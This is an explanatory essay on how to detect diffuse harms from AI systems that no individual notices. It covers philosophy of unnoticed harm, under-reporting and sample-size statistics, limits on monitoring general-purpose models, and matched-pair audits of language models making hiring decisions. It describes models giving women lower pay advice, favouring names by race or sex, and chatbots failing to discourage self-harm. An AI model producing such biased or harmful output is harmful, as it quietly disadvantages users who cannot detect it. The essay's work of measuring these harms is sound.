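# Detecting diffuse harms from AI systems when no individual knows they were affected

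## What a diffuse harm is and why those affected do not notice it

A diffuse harm is spread over many people, none of whom can tell from their own experience that an AI system harmed them. Many harms from AI systems come to light because a victim, such as someone who loses a benefit and suspects the software, complains to a regulator, a court or a journalist. People affected by a diffuse harm don't complain, or they blame something else. The loss shows only as a difference between what happened to them and what would have happened otherwise. Investigators therefore have to look for it in other ways, such as comparing matched cases, running experiments on large groups, searching usage records, or hearing from an insider.

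Here, to harm someone is to make her worse off in some respect than she would otherwise have been, as the philosopher Ben Bramble (2016) puts it in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*. Some philosophers reject this comparative account, and lawyers often require more. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. Data can establish whether someone is worse off than she would otherwise have been, but not whether the setback was wrongful, which is a moral or legal question.

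A diffuse harm does not have to be small. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes a dose of radiation that causes a fatal cancer many years later. The patient notices the cancer but cannot trace it to the dose. If the same source irradiated a million people and thousands of them fell ill, the harm would be both diffuse and terrible.

### The pay-advice example

Take a hypothetical assistant that gives pay advice to 10 million people, half of them women. When users ask what salary to request, it suggests 2% less to women than to men with the same job and experience. On a $60,000 salary a woman reads $58,800 where a man reads $60,000, so she stands to lose $1,200 a year. If all 5 million women follow the advice and their employers pay what they ask, the loss comes to $6 billion a year. That "if" carries a lot of weight: should only one woman in ten end up with the lower salary,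 the total falls to $600 million. No user sees the difference, because each user sees one number, and $58,800 looks like a perfectly sensible number. (Audit studies have found pay gaps in the answers of real models, but these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

The assistant runs on a general-purpose model, an AI model that can be used for many tasks, either directly or inside other companies' products. The model that gives pay advice also explains blood tests and drafts letters to landlords, and another company's software may use it to rank job applicants who have never heard of it. A bank's credit-scoring program does one task, so anyone checking it for bias knows in advance which decisions to compare, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance because users and other companies keep inventing new ones.

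*Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2023), a review of 172 articles and frameworks on algorithmic harm, encountered a version of this problem. A catalogue of harms built around one model is useful for studying that model but much less useful for a finished product, where several models may run at once and the setting affects what goes wrong.

### Unnoticed, unattributed and unproven

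People who don't know that an AI system harmed them can be in quite different positions. Some, such as the women in the pay-advice example, do not notice a loss at all.

Some people notice the harm but do not connect it to AI. Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, compare this to a chemical plant that releases waste into the air once a week. A neighbour who develops asthma knows they have it, but may never suspect the plant because asthma has many other causes, including genes. Similarly, a job applicant whom the same screening software has rejected forty times knows about the rejections but blames the labour market.

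Still others suspect the right cause but cannot prove it. Fallout from American nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962 reached about 400,000 servicemen, some of whom had marched to within three hundred yards of ground zero. Thousands of them, or their survivors, blamed the tests for injuries and deaths. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) reports that courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because claimants could hardly ever prove all the separate exposures needed to cause their injuries.

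All of these count as diffuse harm, because suspecting a harm is not the same as knowing about it. People who don't notice a loss don't complain. Those who notice the loss but not its cause complain to the wrong people, such as a doctor or the employment office. People who suspect the AI system do complain to its maker or a regulator, but their complaints are mixed with those of people who suspect it wrongly. A system for collecting complaints might be able to use those from the last group, but it can do nothing for the women with the lower pay advice.

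Smuha groups most of this under a "knowledge gap", because opaque systems make it difficult to be aware of a harm, and harder still to demonstrate it and establish a causal link. She separates this from a "threshold problem", in which a person knows about the harm but judges it too small to be worth challenging. A woman who learned about her missing $1,200 might well conclude that a lawyer would cost more. An outsider couldn't tell whether she stayed silent for that reason or because she didn't know about the loss, but giving her more information wouldn't lead her to challenge it.

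The total number of people harmed can remain unknown even when some victims know exactly what happened to them. When the US government adopted the facial identification service ID.me for unemployment benefits, the software failed to recognise a man named Bill Baine. He waited for weeks on a screen that listed an appointment in 2 hours and 47 minutes and never updated, and he went months without benefits. Baine knew which system had failed him, so his harm was not diffuse. But Thomas and Bartolo also report that the number of people receiving benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after ID.me arrived. Some of those who stopped receiving benefits were presumably fraudsters. It is unclear how many were people like Baine, and the number can't be worked out from his case alone.

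### Five causes of ignorance

Why can't people tell? At least five things get in the way.

- People see their own treatment and nobody else's. The woman who reads $58,800 does not have a man's answer beside it.
- The effect may be too small to feel. Suppose an assistant's answers run one sentence too long and cost each reader two seconds. Over 500 million answers a day that adds up to about 278,000 hours, and no reader would think to mention it.
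- The system may have shifted the very judgement that a person would use to notice. Someone who writes an essay with a slanted autocomplete can come away leaning towards the slanted opinion without noticing, as experiments have found.
- Nobody may have disclosed the AI. An applicant who receives a two-line rejection pictures a tired recruiter, when in fact a program ranked the applications and no human opened this one.
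- The harm may arrive late. A pupil lets an assistant write every essay for three years, then struggles to write reports in a first job, and by that time a dozen other explanations are available.

These causes add to one another. In the pay-advice example, the main obstacle is that women cannot see men's answers, but the advice also changes what they consider a good offer. A woman who has read $58,800 takes it for the going rate, so an employer's offer of $59,000 seems generous to her even though the advice costs her money.

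A remedy for one cause may therefore leave the others untouched. A law requiring companies to disclose their use of AI would at least give the rejected applicant grounds for suspicion. It would not help the woman asking about her salary, who already knows she is talking to an AI system but cannot see the answer a man would get. A researcher can obtain that answer by sending the same question twice with only the sex changed, which is the basic method of an audit study. Delay is much harder to overcome, because the outcome that matters has not yet happened when the researcher runs the test.

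### Individual, collective and societal harm

The categories so far depend on what victims can know, but Smuha sorts harms by whose interest suffers. Individual harm sets back an interest of an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of such setbacks across a group, whose members may be strangers to one another. Societal harm sets back an interest of society at large that goes beyond the interests of its individual members.

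Smuha gives the example of a biased facial recognition system. It can wrong a particular person of colour, and when it does so repeatedly, it wrongs people of colour as a group. It also damages everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, whatever their skin colour and whether or not the system ever scans them. The pay-advice example has the same three levels of harm. One woman loses $1,200, and women as a group lose $6 billion. Men, and women who never used the assistant, also have an interest in a labour market that pays people equally for equal work, and adding up the lost pay does not measure the damage to that interest.

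Harms of any of these types may or may not be diffuse. When police arrest someone because of a false facial match, that person suffers an individual harm and notices it immediately. Societal harm, however, is nearly always diffuse. According to Smuha, it tends to appear only over the longer term and comes more from widespread repetition of a practice than from any single use. It also tends to have many contributors. Several components may interact within one system, several people may handle its output within one organisation, and many organisations may run similar systems at once, so no single one looks like the cause.

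The classification matters legally because EU law, as Smuha describes it, relies heavily on individuals to challenge practices that injure them, and someone whose own loss is negligible or indiscernible has little to base a lawsuit on. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (2024), a law review article, similarly argues that overlooking certain types of harm, or their cumulative effects, lets problematic AI practices escape legal obligations.

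Smuha proposes environmental law as a model, since it addresses the same difficulty with pollution without relying on injured individuals to come forward. The EU set up an agency that publishes independent information about the state of the environment. Anyone may request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, and members of the public may challenge certain decisions without showing that they were personally harmed.

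The comparison works well except when it comes to measurement. Instruments can measure a pollutant in a river, but Smuha concedes that nothing so direct exists for an interest like the rule of law. She suggests breaking such interests into components, as existing rule-of-law indices do. That may work for tracking a country over time, but an index probably could never isolate the contribution of one AI system, because so many other things affect it. The individual and collective parts of a diffuse harm are easier to measure because they consist of countable outcomes such as salaries.

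### Whether an unnoticed loss harms anyone

Some people will feel that all this effort is misplaced, on the ground that what you don't know can't hurt you. Set out in steps, the objection goes like this:

1. Something harms a person only if it makes that person's experience worse.
2. A loss that a person never notices does not make that person's experience worse.
3. So a loss that a person never notices does not harm that person.
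4. A group suffers harm only if some of its members do.
5. In a supposed diffuse harm, no member of the group notices a loss.
6. So a supposed diffuse harm is not a harm.

Step 4 rules out societal harm in Smuha's sense from the start, but the argument still deserves an answer on its own terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Step 1 to Epicurus, who held that everything good and bad lies in sensation and concluded that death is nothing to us.

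For most diffuse harms, the argument fails at step 2, whether or not Epicurus was right. A woman with $1,200 less a year rents a slightly worse flat or takes longer to clear a debt. Her experience is worse than it would have been, but she doesn't know there was an alternative. The objection seems plausible because it confuses failing to notice a loss with failing to feel its effects. Step 5 also fails when people notice the loss but not its cause, as with the asthma sufferer.

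In the remaining cases, the person feels no effect at all. With the higher salary, a woman might have saved the entire difference and died before she could spend any of it. If the lower salary changed nothing in her experience, did the assistant harm her?

Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970) gives the classic reasons for answering yes. If step 1 were true, a man betrayed by his friends and ridiculed behind his back by his acquaintances would suffer no misfortune as long as he never found out. Nagel also describes an intelligent adult reduced by a brain injury to the condition of a contented infant. The patient does not mind, but most people think something dreadful has happened to him. Nagel concludes that we should judge a person's fortunes by his history and possibilities, not just his current state. A later version of the essay adds that learning of a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal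 is bad, and that the reverse explanation would be odd. On this view, the woman who died with smaller savings did lose something, because the assistant's advice closed off a better-paid life that had been open to her.

The best reply comes from Bramble, who defends step 1 under the name "experience requirement". He argues that if things could harm or benefit us without affecting our experience, they could do so after our deaths. But Van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame did not make his life any less unfortunate. Bramble concludes that events after death do not benefit or harm us, and that the simplest explanation is that nothing does unless it affects our experience. He grants that the argument is not decisive, since posthumous goods might count for a little without making up for a miserable life.

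Defenders of the requirement can also explain away the intuition about betrayal. The podcast Mortality Matters points out that a secret betrayal usually has effects the victim feels. A spouse may grow cold, or children may stop answering the phone, and the victim never learns why. *Death does not harm the one who dies*, which sides with Epicurus, describes one exchange among philosophers over Nagel's betrayal cases that has gone on for three decades without a clear conclusion.

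It has little practical importance, though, because Bramble's own position allows for plenty of unnoticed harm. He distinguishes having an experience from being aware of it, and thinks people are often wrong about their own feelings. One of his examples, borrowed from Daniel Haybron, is a person who doesn't realise they have been tense until they get a massage. So even a philosopher who accepts step 1 can hold that an AI system made millions of people slightly more anxious without any of them realising it. Bramble's position excludes only losses that have no effect on experience, and someone measuring salaries would count those anyway.

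Parfit argues that effects too small to perceive, as the loss of two seconds of a reader's time may be, can still add up to serious harm. His example is the case of the harmless torturers. In the "bad old days", each of a thousand torturers had one victim and turned a switch a thousand times. No single turn made a perceptible difference, but a thousand turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit says it would be absurd to conclude that none of the torturers does wrong.

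A short proof shows that two assumptions about pain cannot both hold in this case. The first, (A), is that pain cannot become worse by an amount too small to notice. The second, (B), is that if *x* is no worse than *y* and *y* is no worse than *z*, then *x* is no worse than *z*. Let *p*(*n*) be the victim's pain after *n* turns of the switch. (A) implies that *p*(1) is no worse than *p*(0), *p*(2) is no worse than *p*(1), and so on up to *p*(1000). (B) then implies that *p*(1000) is no worse than *p*(0), although *p*(0) is mild and *p*(1000) is agony. Parfit rejects (A) on the grounds that a person can mind a pain slightly more without being able to tell. Someone who rejects (B) instead must still admit that acts can together make a person's pain much worse even if no single act makes anyone's pain worse.

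Parfit supplied the best reply. He imagined a single torturer whose victims are already, from natural causes, in about as much pain as five hundred turns would cause. The torturer adds one more turn. Nobody's pain gets perceptibly worse, and he is not part of any group that together makes it so. Parfit was inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly but knew many people who disagreed, so in 1984 he preferred to rest the argument on what groups do together. That would be a problem for diffuse harms, because one assistant that wastes two seconds of everybody's time is more like the lone torturer than like a group of torturers.

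Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the concession. Suppose the machines are already half primed when someone presses the button. Parfit asks how it could matter morally whether other torturers or a flash of lightning primed them, when the effect on the victims is the same. He now thought it better to judge each act by its own total effect. The draft also notes that the doubt about imperceptible pain does not arise for trivial losses of money or time. The pay-advice example is therefore less open to doubt than the torturers example, since $1,200 is missing from a bank account whether or not its owner notices. This does not settle how much weight small losses deserve when they add up. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* explains that philosophers still disagree over whether a negligible harm to each of many people could ever be as serious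 a wrong as a substantial harm to one.

Parfit thought people resist the conclusion because common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does great harm affects particular people badly enough for them to resent it. In such communities, it is plausible that if nobody has a complaint, nobody has been harmed. This rule of thumb fails when a single act can slightly affect millions of people.

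Shrader-Frechette accepts Parfit's conclusion but thinks pain is the wrong model for it. She would use the probability of harm to describe typical real cases, in which people's interests are damaged without their knowledge or people are painlessly exposed to dangerous chemicals. The change of model matters because a $6 billion loss need not be a 2% loss for everyone. The 5 million women would lose the same total if an assistant wrongly talked one in fifty of them out of a $60,000 job. Forty-nine in fifty would lose nothing, and the rest would know they had no job but not whether the advice was to blame, since people turn down or miss out on jobs for many reasons.

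Vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, follows the same pattern. Shrader-Frechette notes that scientists know the probability of liver cancer at a given level of exposure but cannot say with certainty that the chemical caused any particular patient's cancer. A Michigan court faced a similar problem with the drug diethylstilbestrol. Some manufacturer had caused each victim's harm, but nobody could establish which one. The court combined the claims and divided liability among the manufacturers by their shares of the Michigan market.

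## What it takes to detect a harm from data

The link between smoking and lung cancer becomes clear when researchers compare many smokers with many non-smokers. A single patient's case cannot show that smoking causes the disease, because some people who have never smoked get it too. Detecting a diffuse harm from an AI system requires the same things: a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, a count of the people or conversations that could have produced the harm, and enough cases to tell a real difference from chance.

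### Comparison, exposure and cases

A counterfactual comparison compares what happened to a person with what would have happened had one thing been different. Researchers can sometimes come close to doing this directly with an AI system by asking it the same question about pay twice, changing only the person's sex, and comparing the answers. They can't do this with a career or a state of mind, because they can't observe the same person's life both ways, so they compare groups instead. Ideally, they assign people to the groups at random, as in a drug trial. If they can't, they can use the background rate, which is how often the same bad outcome occurs without the AI system.

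*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide to judging suspected drug risks, describes how to compare the number of cases observed with the number expected anyway. Suppose 100,000 people use an assistant for a year, and a certain illness normally strikes 1 person in 10,000 each year. About ten users should fall ill. If investigators find twenty, the probability of that many or more arising by chance is about 0.3%, so the excess probably needs explaining. If 300,000 people had used the assistant, the background rate would predict thirty cases, and the same twenty would look reassuring.

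The guide also suggests repeating the calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten, in case most went unreported. Two hundred cases among 300,000 users would again be alarming. So the conclusion can depend on how many people used the product and what share of cases was reported.

For AI systems, both are usually missing. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, and note that outsiders rarely know how many people interact with a system or how many decisions it automates.

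### How a harm becomes a report

The expected number of reports of a harm is a product of five terms:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × chance of noticing × chance of attributing it to AI × chance of reporting

Each chance applies only to people who passed the previous step. For instance, the chance of reporting is the chance that someone who noticed the harm and blamed AI for it will report it. The total number of reports also includes mistaken ones from people the AI system did not harm.

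Epidemiologists have long worked with a chain like this. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* lists what must happen before laboratory surveillance counts a case: the sick person seeks medical care, someone submits a specimen, the laboratory tests for the right microbe and finds it, and the result reaches the health authorities. The researchers multiply the confirmed cases to account for those missed when a step fails.

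True cases can far outnumber reported ones. For infections with the bacterium campylobacter, *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe* gives figures of 47 true cases per reported case in the EU and 40,000 in Bulgaria. The uncertainties are large, but with these figures, two places with the same amount of disease could report case counts that differ more than 800-fold. For medicines, *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites a review of 37 studies by Hazell and Shakir, which found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. The figure was 95% for serious or severe reactions, so the severity of a harm does not ensure that it is reported.

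Because the terms multiply, the number of reports can rise while the harm rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues show this with conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged thoughts of suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's incident database | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
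| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Entries per million harmful conversations | 3.3 | 19 | × 5.8 |

Exposure to chatbots tripled and the rate of harm nearly halved, so more people came to harm in total. Each harmful conversation also became about six times as likely to be recorded in the database, so someone who saw only the database would conclude that chatbots had become almost ten times as dangerous.

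The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and OpenAI had measured bad responses on a set of challenging conversations, so the rates may be too high. Many of the 77 entries were duplicates or general articles, and only three individual cases remained after a clean-up, compared with one the year before. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their estimates, they found a 59% probability that exposure rose while the rate fell, and a 10% probability that the rate rose. The remaining 31% was inconclusive.

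A diffuse harm pushes the noticing term towards zero, which keeps the number of reports low even when the other terms are large. Suppose the pay assistant has a second fault that locks 1 woman in 1,000 out of her account. All of them notice, half blame the AI, and a tenth of those send a report. With 5 million women, that makes 5,000,000 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 250 reports. The lower pay advice reaches all 5 million, but perhaps only 1 in 100,000 ever compares her answer with a man's. The pay fault therefore produces 5,000,000 × 1 × 0.00001 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5 reports, about a hundredth as many as the account fault, even though it affects a thousand times as many women.

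A job applicant whom the same software has rejected forty times is almost certain to notice the rejections but very unlikely to attribute them to the software, so the harm is still unlikely to be reported. Slow harms are hard both to notice and to attribute. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, acknowledges that growing dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report.

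Companies that run AI systems use automated monitors as well as complaints to find problems, but the monitors miss some. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. It adds that providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffused effects, and that detection then relies entirely on reports from those affected. The lower pay advice would therefore go undetected, because the people who received it would not know to report it.

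Reports can still provide evidence about harm rates when nobody knows how likely people are to notice and report a harm, provided that likelihood does not differ much between groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test. For example, a group might make up 10% of a system's users but 17.5% of the reports, which is 1.75 times its share of users. If the group's number of reports per actual harm (its report-to-incidence ratio) is at most 1.25 times the average, its harm rate must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. Drug regulators use a related calculation, disproportionality analysis, which flags a product when one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of its reports.

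Dai and colleagues' test identified groups already known to suffer more harm in records of vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed them. The test requires that someone know what share of all users each group makes up, and that enough victims notice something and report it. Diffuse harms from AI usually don't meet these conditions.

### How many cases are enough

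Suppose a reviewer checks 3,000 conversations and finds no harm. If the true harm rate is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 people harmed among 10 million users.

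The rule of three assumes that the reviewer would recognise a harm on sight. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for medical studies, advises readers who see "zero events" to first ask how thorough the search was. A reviewer who reads 3,000 conversations but catches only one harm in ten has in effect checked 300, so the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the 3,000 conversations are with women about pay, the reviewer will find nothing wrong because each salary looks sensible on its own. Applying the rule of three would then wrongly suggest that the fault is rare, even though it affected all 3,000.

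Telling two rates apart takes far more data than ruling out a high one. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates in two groups of equal size. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the number of cases needed in each group as

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value of *a* depends on the false alarm rate the tester will accept, and is 1.96 at the usual rate of 5%. The value of *b* depends on statistical power, the probability that the test detects the difference if it exists, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

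Say a bad outcome strikes 0.10% of people who don't use an assistant and 0.12% of those who do. Among 10 million users that is 2,000 extra victims. The formula gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001199) / 0.0002² ≈ 431,000

So a study would need about 431,000 users and as many non-users. In Gan's own example, where an event affects 30% of one group and 50% of the other, a study needs about 93 people in each. The sample for the smaller difference is so much larger mainly because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the same relationship for averages, where halving the expected effect quadruples the sample.

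A well-designed comparison can reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose that real salaries for a job vary with a standard deviation of $30,000. Detecting a $1,200 gap between the average pay of men and women would take about 9,800 people of each sex. But if researchers send the assistant the same question many times, changing only the person's sex, its answers might vary with a standard deviation of only $3,000, and about 100 answers for each sex would be enough. The second study needs a hundredth of the data because it removes most of the variation unrelated to sex. However, it measures the gap in the assistant's advice rather than the gap in actual pay.

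These figures also apply only if the investigators know which subgroup to test. If they don't, they might test 1,000 subgroups, such as nurses over fifty or Spanish-speaking tenants. At the 5% significance level, about 50 would appear harmed by chance even if none were, so one truly harmed subgroup would be hard to pick out.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each subgroup must pass at the 0.005% level. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all thousand tests at 5% or less, but it also makes real harms harder to detect. In the formula, *a* rises from 1.96 to 4.06, and the number needed per group rises from 431,000 to about 1.32 million. If the investigators stick with 431,000, their power to detect such a harm drops from 80% to about 10%. Milder corrections allow a few false alarms in return for more power. Another approach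 is to use the first search to pick out suspicious subgroups, then test only those on fresh data. A company that handles millions of conversations a day can easily do this, but almost anyone else would struggle to get enough data.

The samples may also provide less evidence than their size suggests. Gan warns that the standard formulas treat cases as independent. Fifty conversations with the same user provide less evidence about how the system treats people than fifty conversations with different users.

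### Finding a harm, measuring it and proving its cause

A method that is good at discovering harms can still be unable to measure how common they are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting partly because it can reveal new risks without regulators having to specify them beforehand. A single puzzling complaint may be enough to start an inquiry, but it doesn't show how often the harm occurs. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports allow people to discover harms, but that someone must aggregate the reports before anyone can act.

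Measuring a harm starts with a precise question, such as how many conversations of a certain kind went wrong in a year, so someone must already have thought of the harm. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method will not identify emergent ways of causing harm.

A high rate of harm among an AI system's users does not prove that the system caused it. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of antidepressants. Doctors prescribe them to people with severe depression, who are more likely to have suicidal thoughts with or without the drug, so the drug can appear to cause thoughts that come from the illness. Studies of chatbots and suicide face the same problem, since people who confide in a chatbot late at night may already be in a worse state than people who don't. The paper also describes a patient who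 takes a painkiller for chest pain and then has a heart attack. The pain was an early sign of the attack, and the painkiller did not cause it. The same pattern occurs when someone asks an assistant about odd symptoms a week before a diagnosis.

Such hidden differences can most easily explain away small effects, including diffuse harms. Claims based on small effects also fare badly in court. Hammad and colleagues describe a review of 31 American toxic-exposure cases that examined whether courts require a doubled risk before accepting that a product "more likely than not" caused an injury. References to that threshold seemed to be increasing but were not yet widespread. If a product doubles the risk, half of the cases among its users would have happened anyway. If it raises the risk from 0.10% to 0.12%, five in six would have. So even if investigators proved beyond reasonable doubt that an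 assistant had harmed 2,000 people, any given claimant would probably not be one of them.

### Six questions to ask of any method

Any method for detecting diffuse harms can be judged by the answers to six questions.

- Does a victim have to notice the harm? If so, the method will miss most diffuse harms however many reports it collects.
- Does it supply a comparison? Without one, investigators can't tell $58,800 from a fair answer.
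- Is the exposure known? If not, a rising count may mean only that more people use the system.
- Can it find harms that nobody foresaw?
- Who must grant access? A method that relies on a company's records works only for as long as the company, or a law, allows it.
- What does each new model version or use cost? A study that takes a year and covers one use of one version may be out of date on the day it appears.

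### Why general-purpose models make every answer worse

No fixed set of checks can cover a general-purpose model, because its uses are open-ended. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers and was written for the US standards agency NIST, lists as one barrier that monitoring depends heavily on the use. Checks built for medical questions won't catch bad pay advice. Many uses are also rare. If pay questions make up 1 conversation in 10,000, collecting 431,000 of them means searching more than 4 billion conversations. Testing 1,000 subgroups in each of 100 uses would also produce about 5,000 false alarms on average.

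The comparison investigators need is hard to make because users tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages and expect nobody else to read it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests that users could donate their conversations or analysts could work with anonymised data. But donors may not resemble other users, and anonymising tends to remove details, such as name, sex and age, that would reveal unequal treatment. The conversation also usually ends before the harm begins, so a chat log contains the advice to ask for $58,800 but not the salary that the woman accepted a month later.

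Personalisation makes it harder to define a fair comparison. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may draw on months of chat when it answers, so a researcher who changes only the name on a fresh account tests a situation that few real users are in. Changing the whole history along with the name would be more realistic, but a different answer could then have many causes. Models can also answer the same question differently each time, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence that the name mattered.

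Models also change while researchers are studying them. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. If a provider replaces a model before researchers have collected enough cases, the researchers can either start again or pool data from both versions, which may obscure a fault that only one version had. The problem is worse for harms that develop slowly. A pupil who lets an assistant write every essay for three years will have used several models, and testing the current one cannot establish what the earlier ones did.

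When one company builds a product on another's model, the evidence of harm is split between them. Stein and colleagues distinguish the developer who trains a model, the host who runs it on servers, and the application company whose product people use. One company may do all three, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but when the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4, the developer and the application company were different firms. In recruitment, the application company may know which applicants its software rejected, while the developer sees only text, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, and the applicant sees neither. Calculating a harm rate would require joining these records, but Rao and colleagues note that privacy law and promises to business customers may prevent companies from sharing them.

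Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, are the extreme case. Stein and colleagues point out that when a cloud company runs a copy, that company still processes the usage data. When people run copies on their own machines, no provider can observe how they are used. One NIST workshop participant called open-weight models "impossible to retract". Researchers, however, can download a copy, query it as often as they like without asking permission, and return to the same version years later. This makes it easier to find out how a model treats men and women who ask about pay, but it doesn't help researchers find out how many people have asked.

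## Audit studies with matched pairs

In an audit study, researchers submit matched cases that differ in one trait and compare the outcomes. A researcher who sends an employer the same job application under two names can see how the employer answers each one, which a rejected applicant never finds out. Audit studies don't depend on anyone noticing a harm or complaining about it, so they are one of the few ways to detect an unnoticed gap like the one in the pay-advice example.

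### From job applications to prompts

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Some had typically White names, such as Emily and Greg, and others had typically Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. The résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

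Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Black names lowered the employer reply rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). Gao and colleagues put the gap at 1.6 points when comparing applications to the same employer. At either rate, someone with a Black name who sends fifty applications loses about one reply on average and can't tell which employer would otherwise have replied.

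With a language model in place of the employer, an audit has five steps.

1. Write a base case, such as a résumé and a job posting.
2. Copy it and change only the signal of the trait, usually a name.
3. Send each copy to the model in a separate conversation with the same instructions. (Some auditors put the copies side by side and ask for a ranking instead.)
4. Turn each answer into something countable, such as a yes, a score or a salary.
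5. Compare the outcomes within each pair, then average over many pairs, because a single pair can differ by chance.

A consistent difference shows that the signal changed the answers, but not necessarily that race or sex did, since a name is also a clue to income, education and citizenship. The model may also interpret the signal differently than the auditor intended. When Keita and colleagues asked four models which ethnic group each fictitious candidate belonged to, the models named the intended group almost every time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, but only 8% of the time for White candidates, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell.

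### A yes-or-no audit of fourteen models

Gao and colleagues copied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as they could. They took about 6,000 real job postings and built four pairs of candidates for each, with the two candidates in a pair identical except that one had a White name and the other a Black name. They told each of fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and say whether the candidate should get a phone interview. That made 24,024 pairs per model.

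The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It answered yes only for the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs, and only for the candidate with the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, about the same as Kline, Rose and Walters found among human recruiters.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a split. It sets aside the pairs with matching answers, which contain no information about the direction of a gap. If names made no difference, the remaining "discordant" pairs should fall either way like tosses of a coin. Let *b* be the number of discordant pairs that favour the White name and *c* the number that favour the Black name. The test statistic is

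χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

At the usual 5% level, a test statistic above 3.84 counts as statistically significant. For comparison, 1,396 coin tosses should give about 698 heads, and a result more than 40 away from that would be unusual, but the White names got 953.

The test treats the pairs as independent, which isn't quite true when four of them share a job posting. So Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis using postings instead of pairs as the unit of analysis, and their conclusions held.

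None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing fourteen models. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained newer models to avoid bias. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so the comparison between older and newer models depends on that one system.

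The experiment also differed from a real hiring decision. The models had to answer in one word, with any hidden reasoning switched off. They saw the company, job title, location and date but no job description. No real employer took part, and the products that employers buy may add their own instructions, score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them, and pass a shortlist to a person. The 2.12 points therefore describe one model's response to one prompt, and no one can work out from them how many Black applicants lost an interview.

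### Where a pay gap comes from

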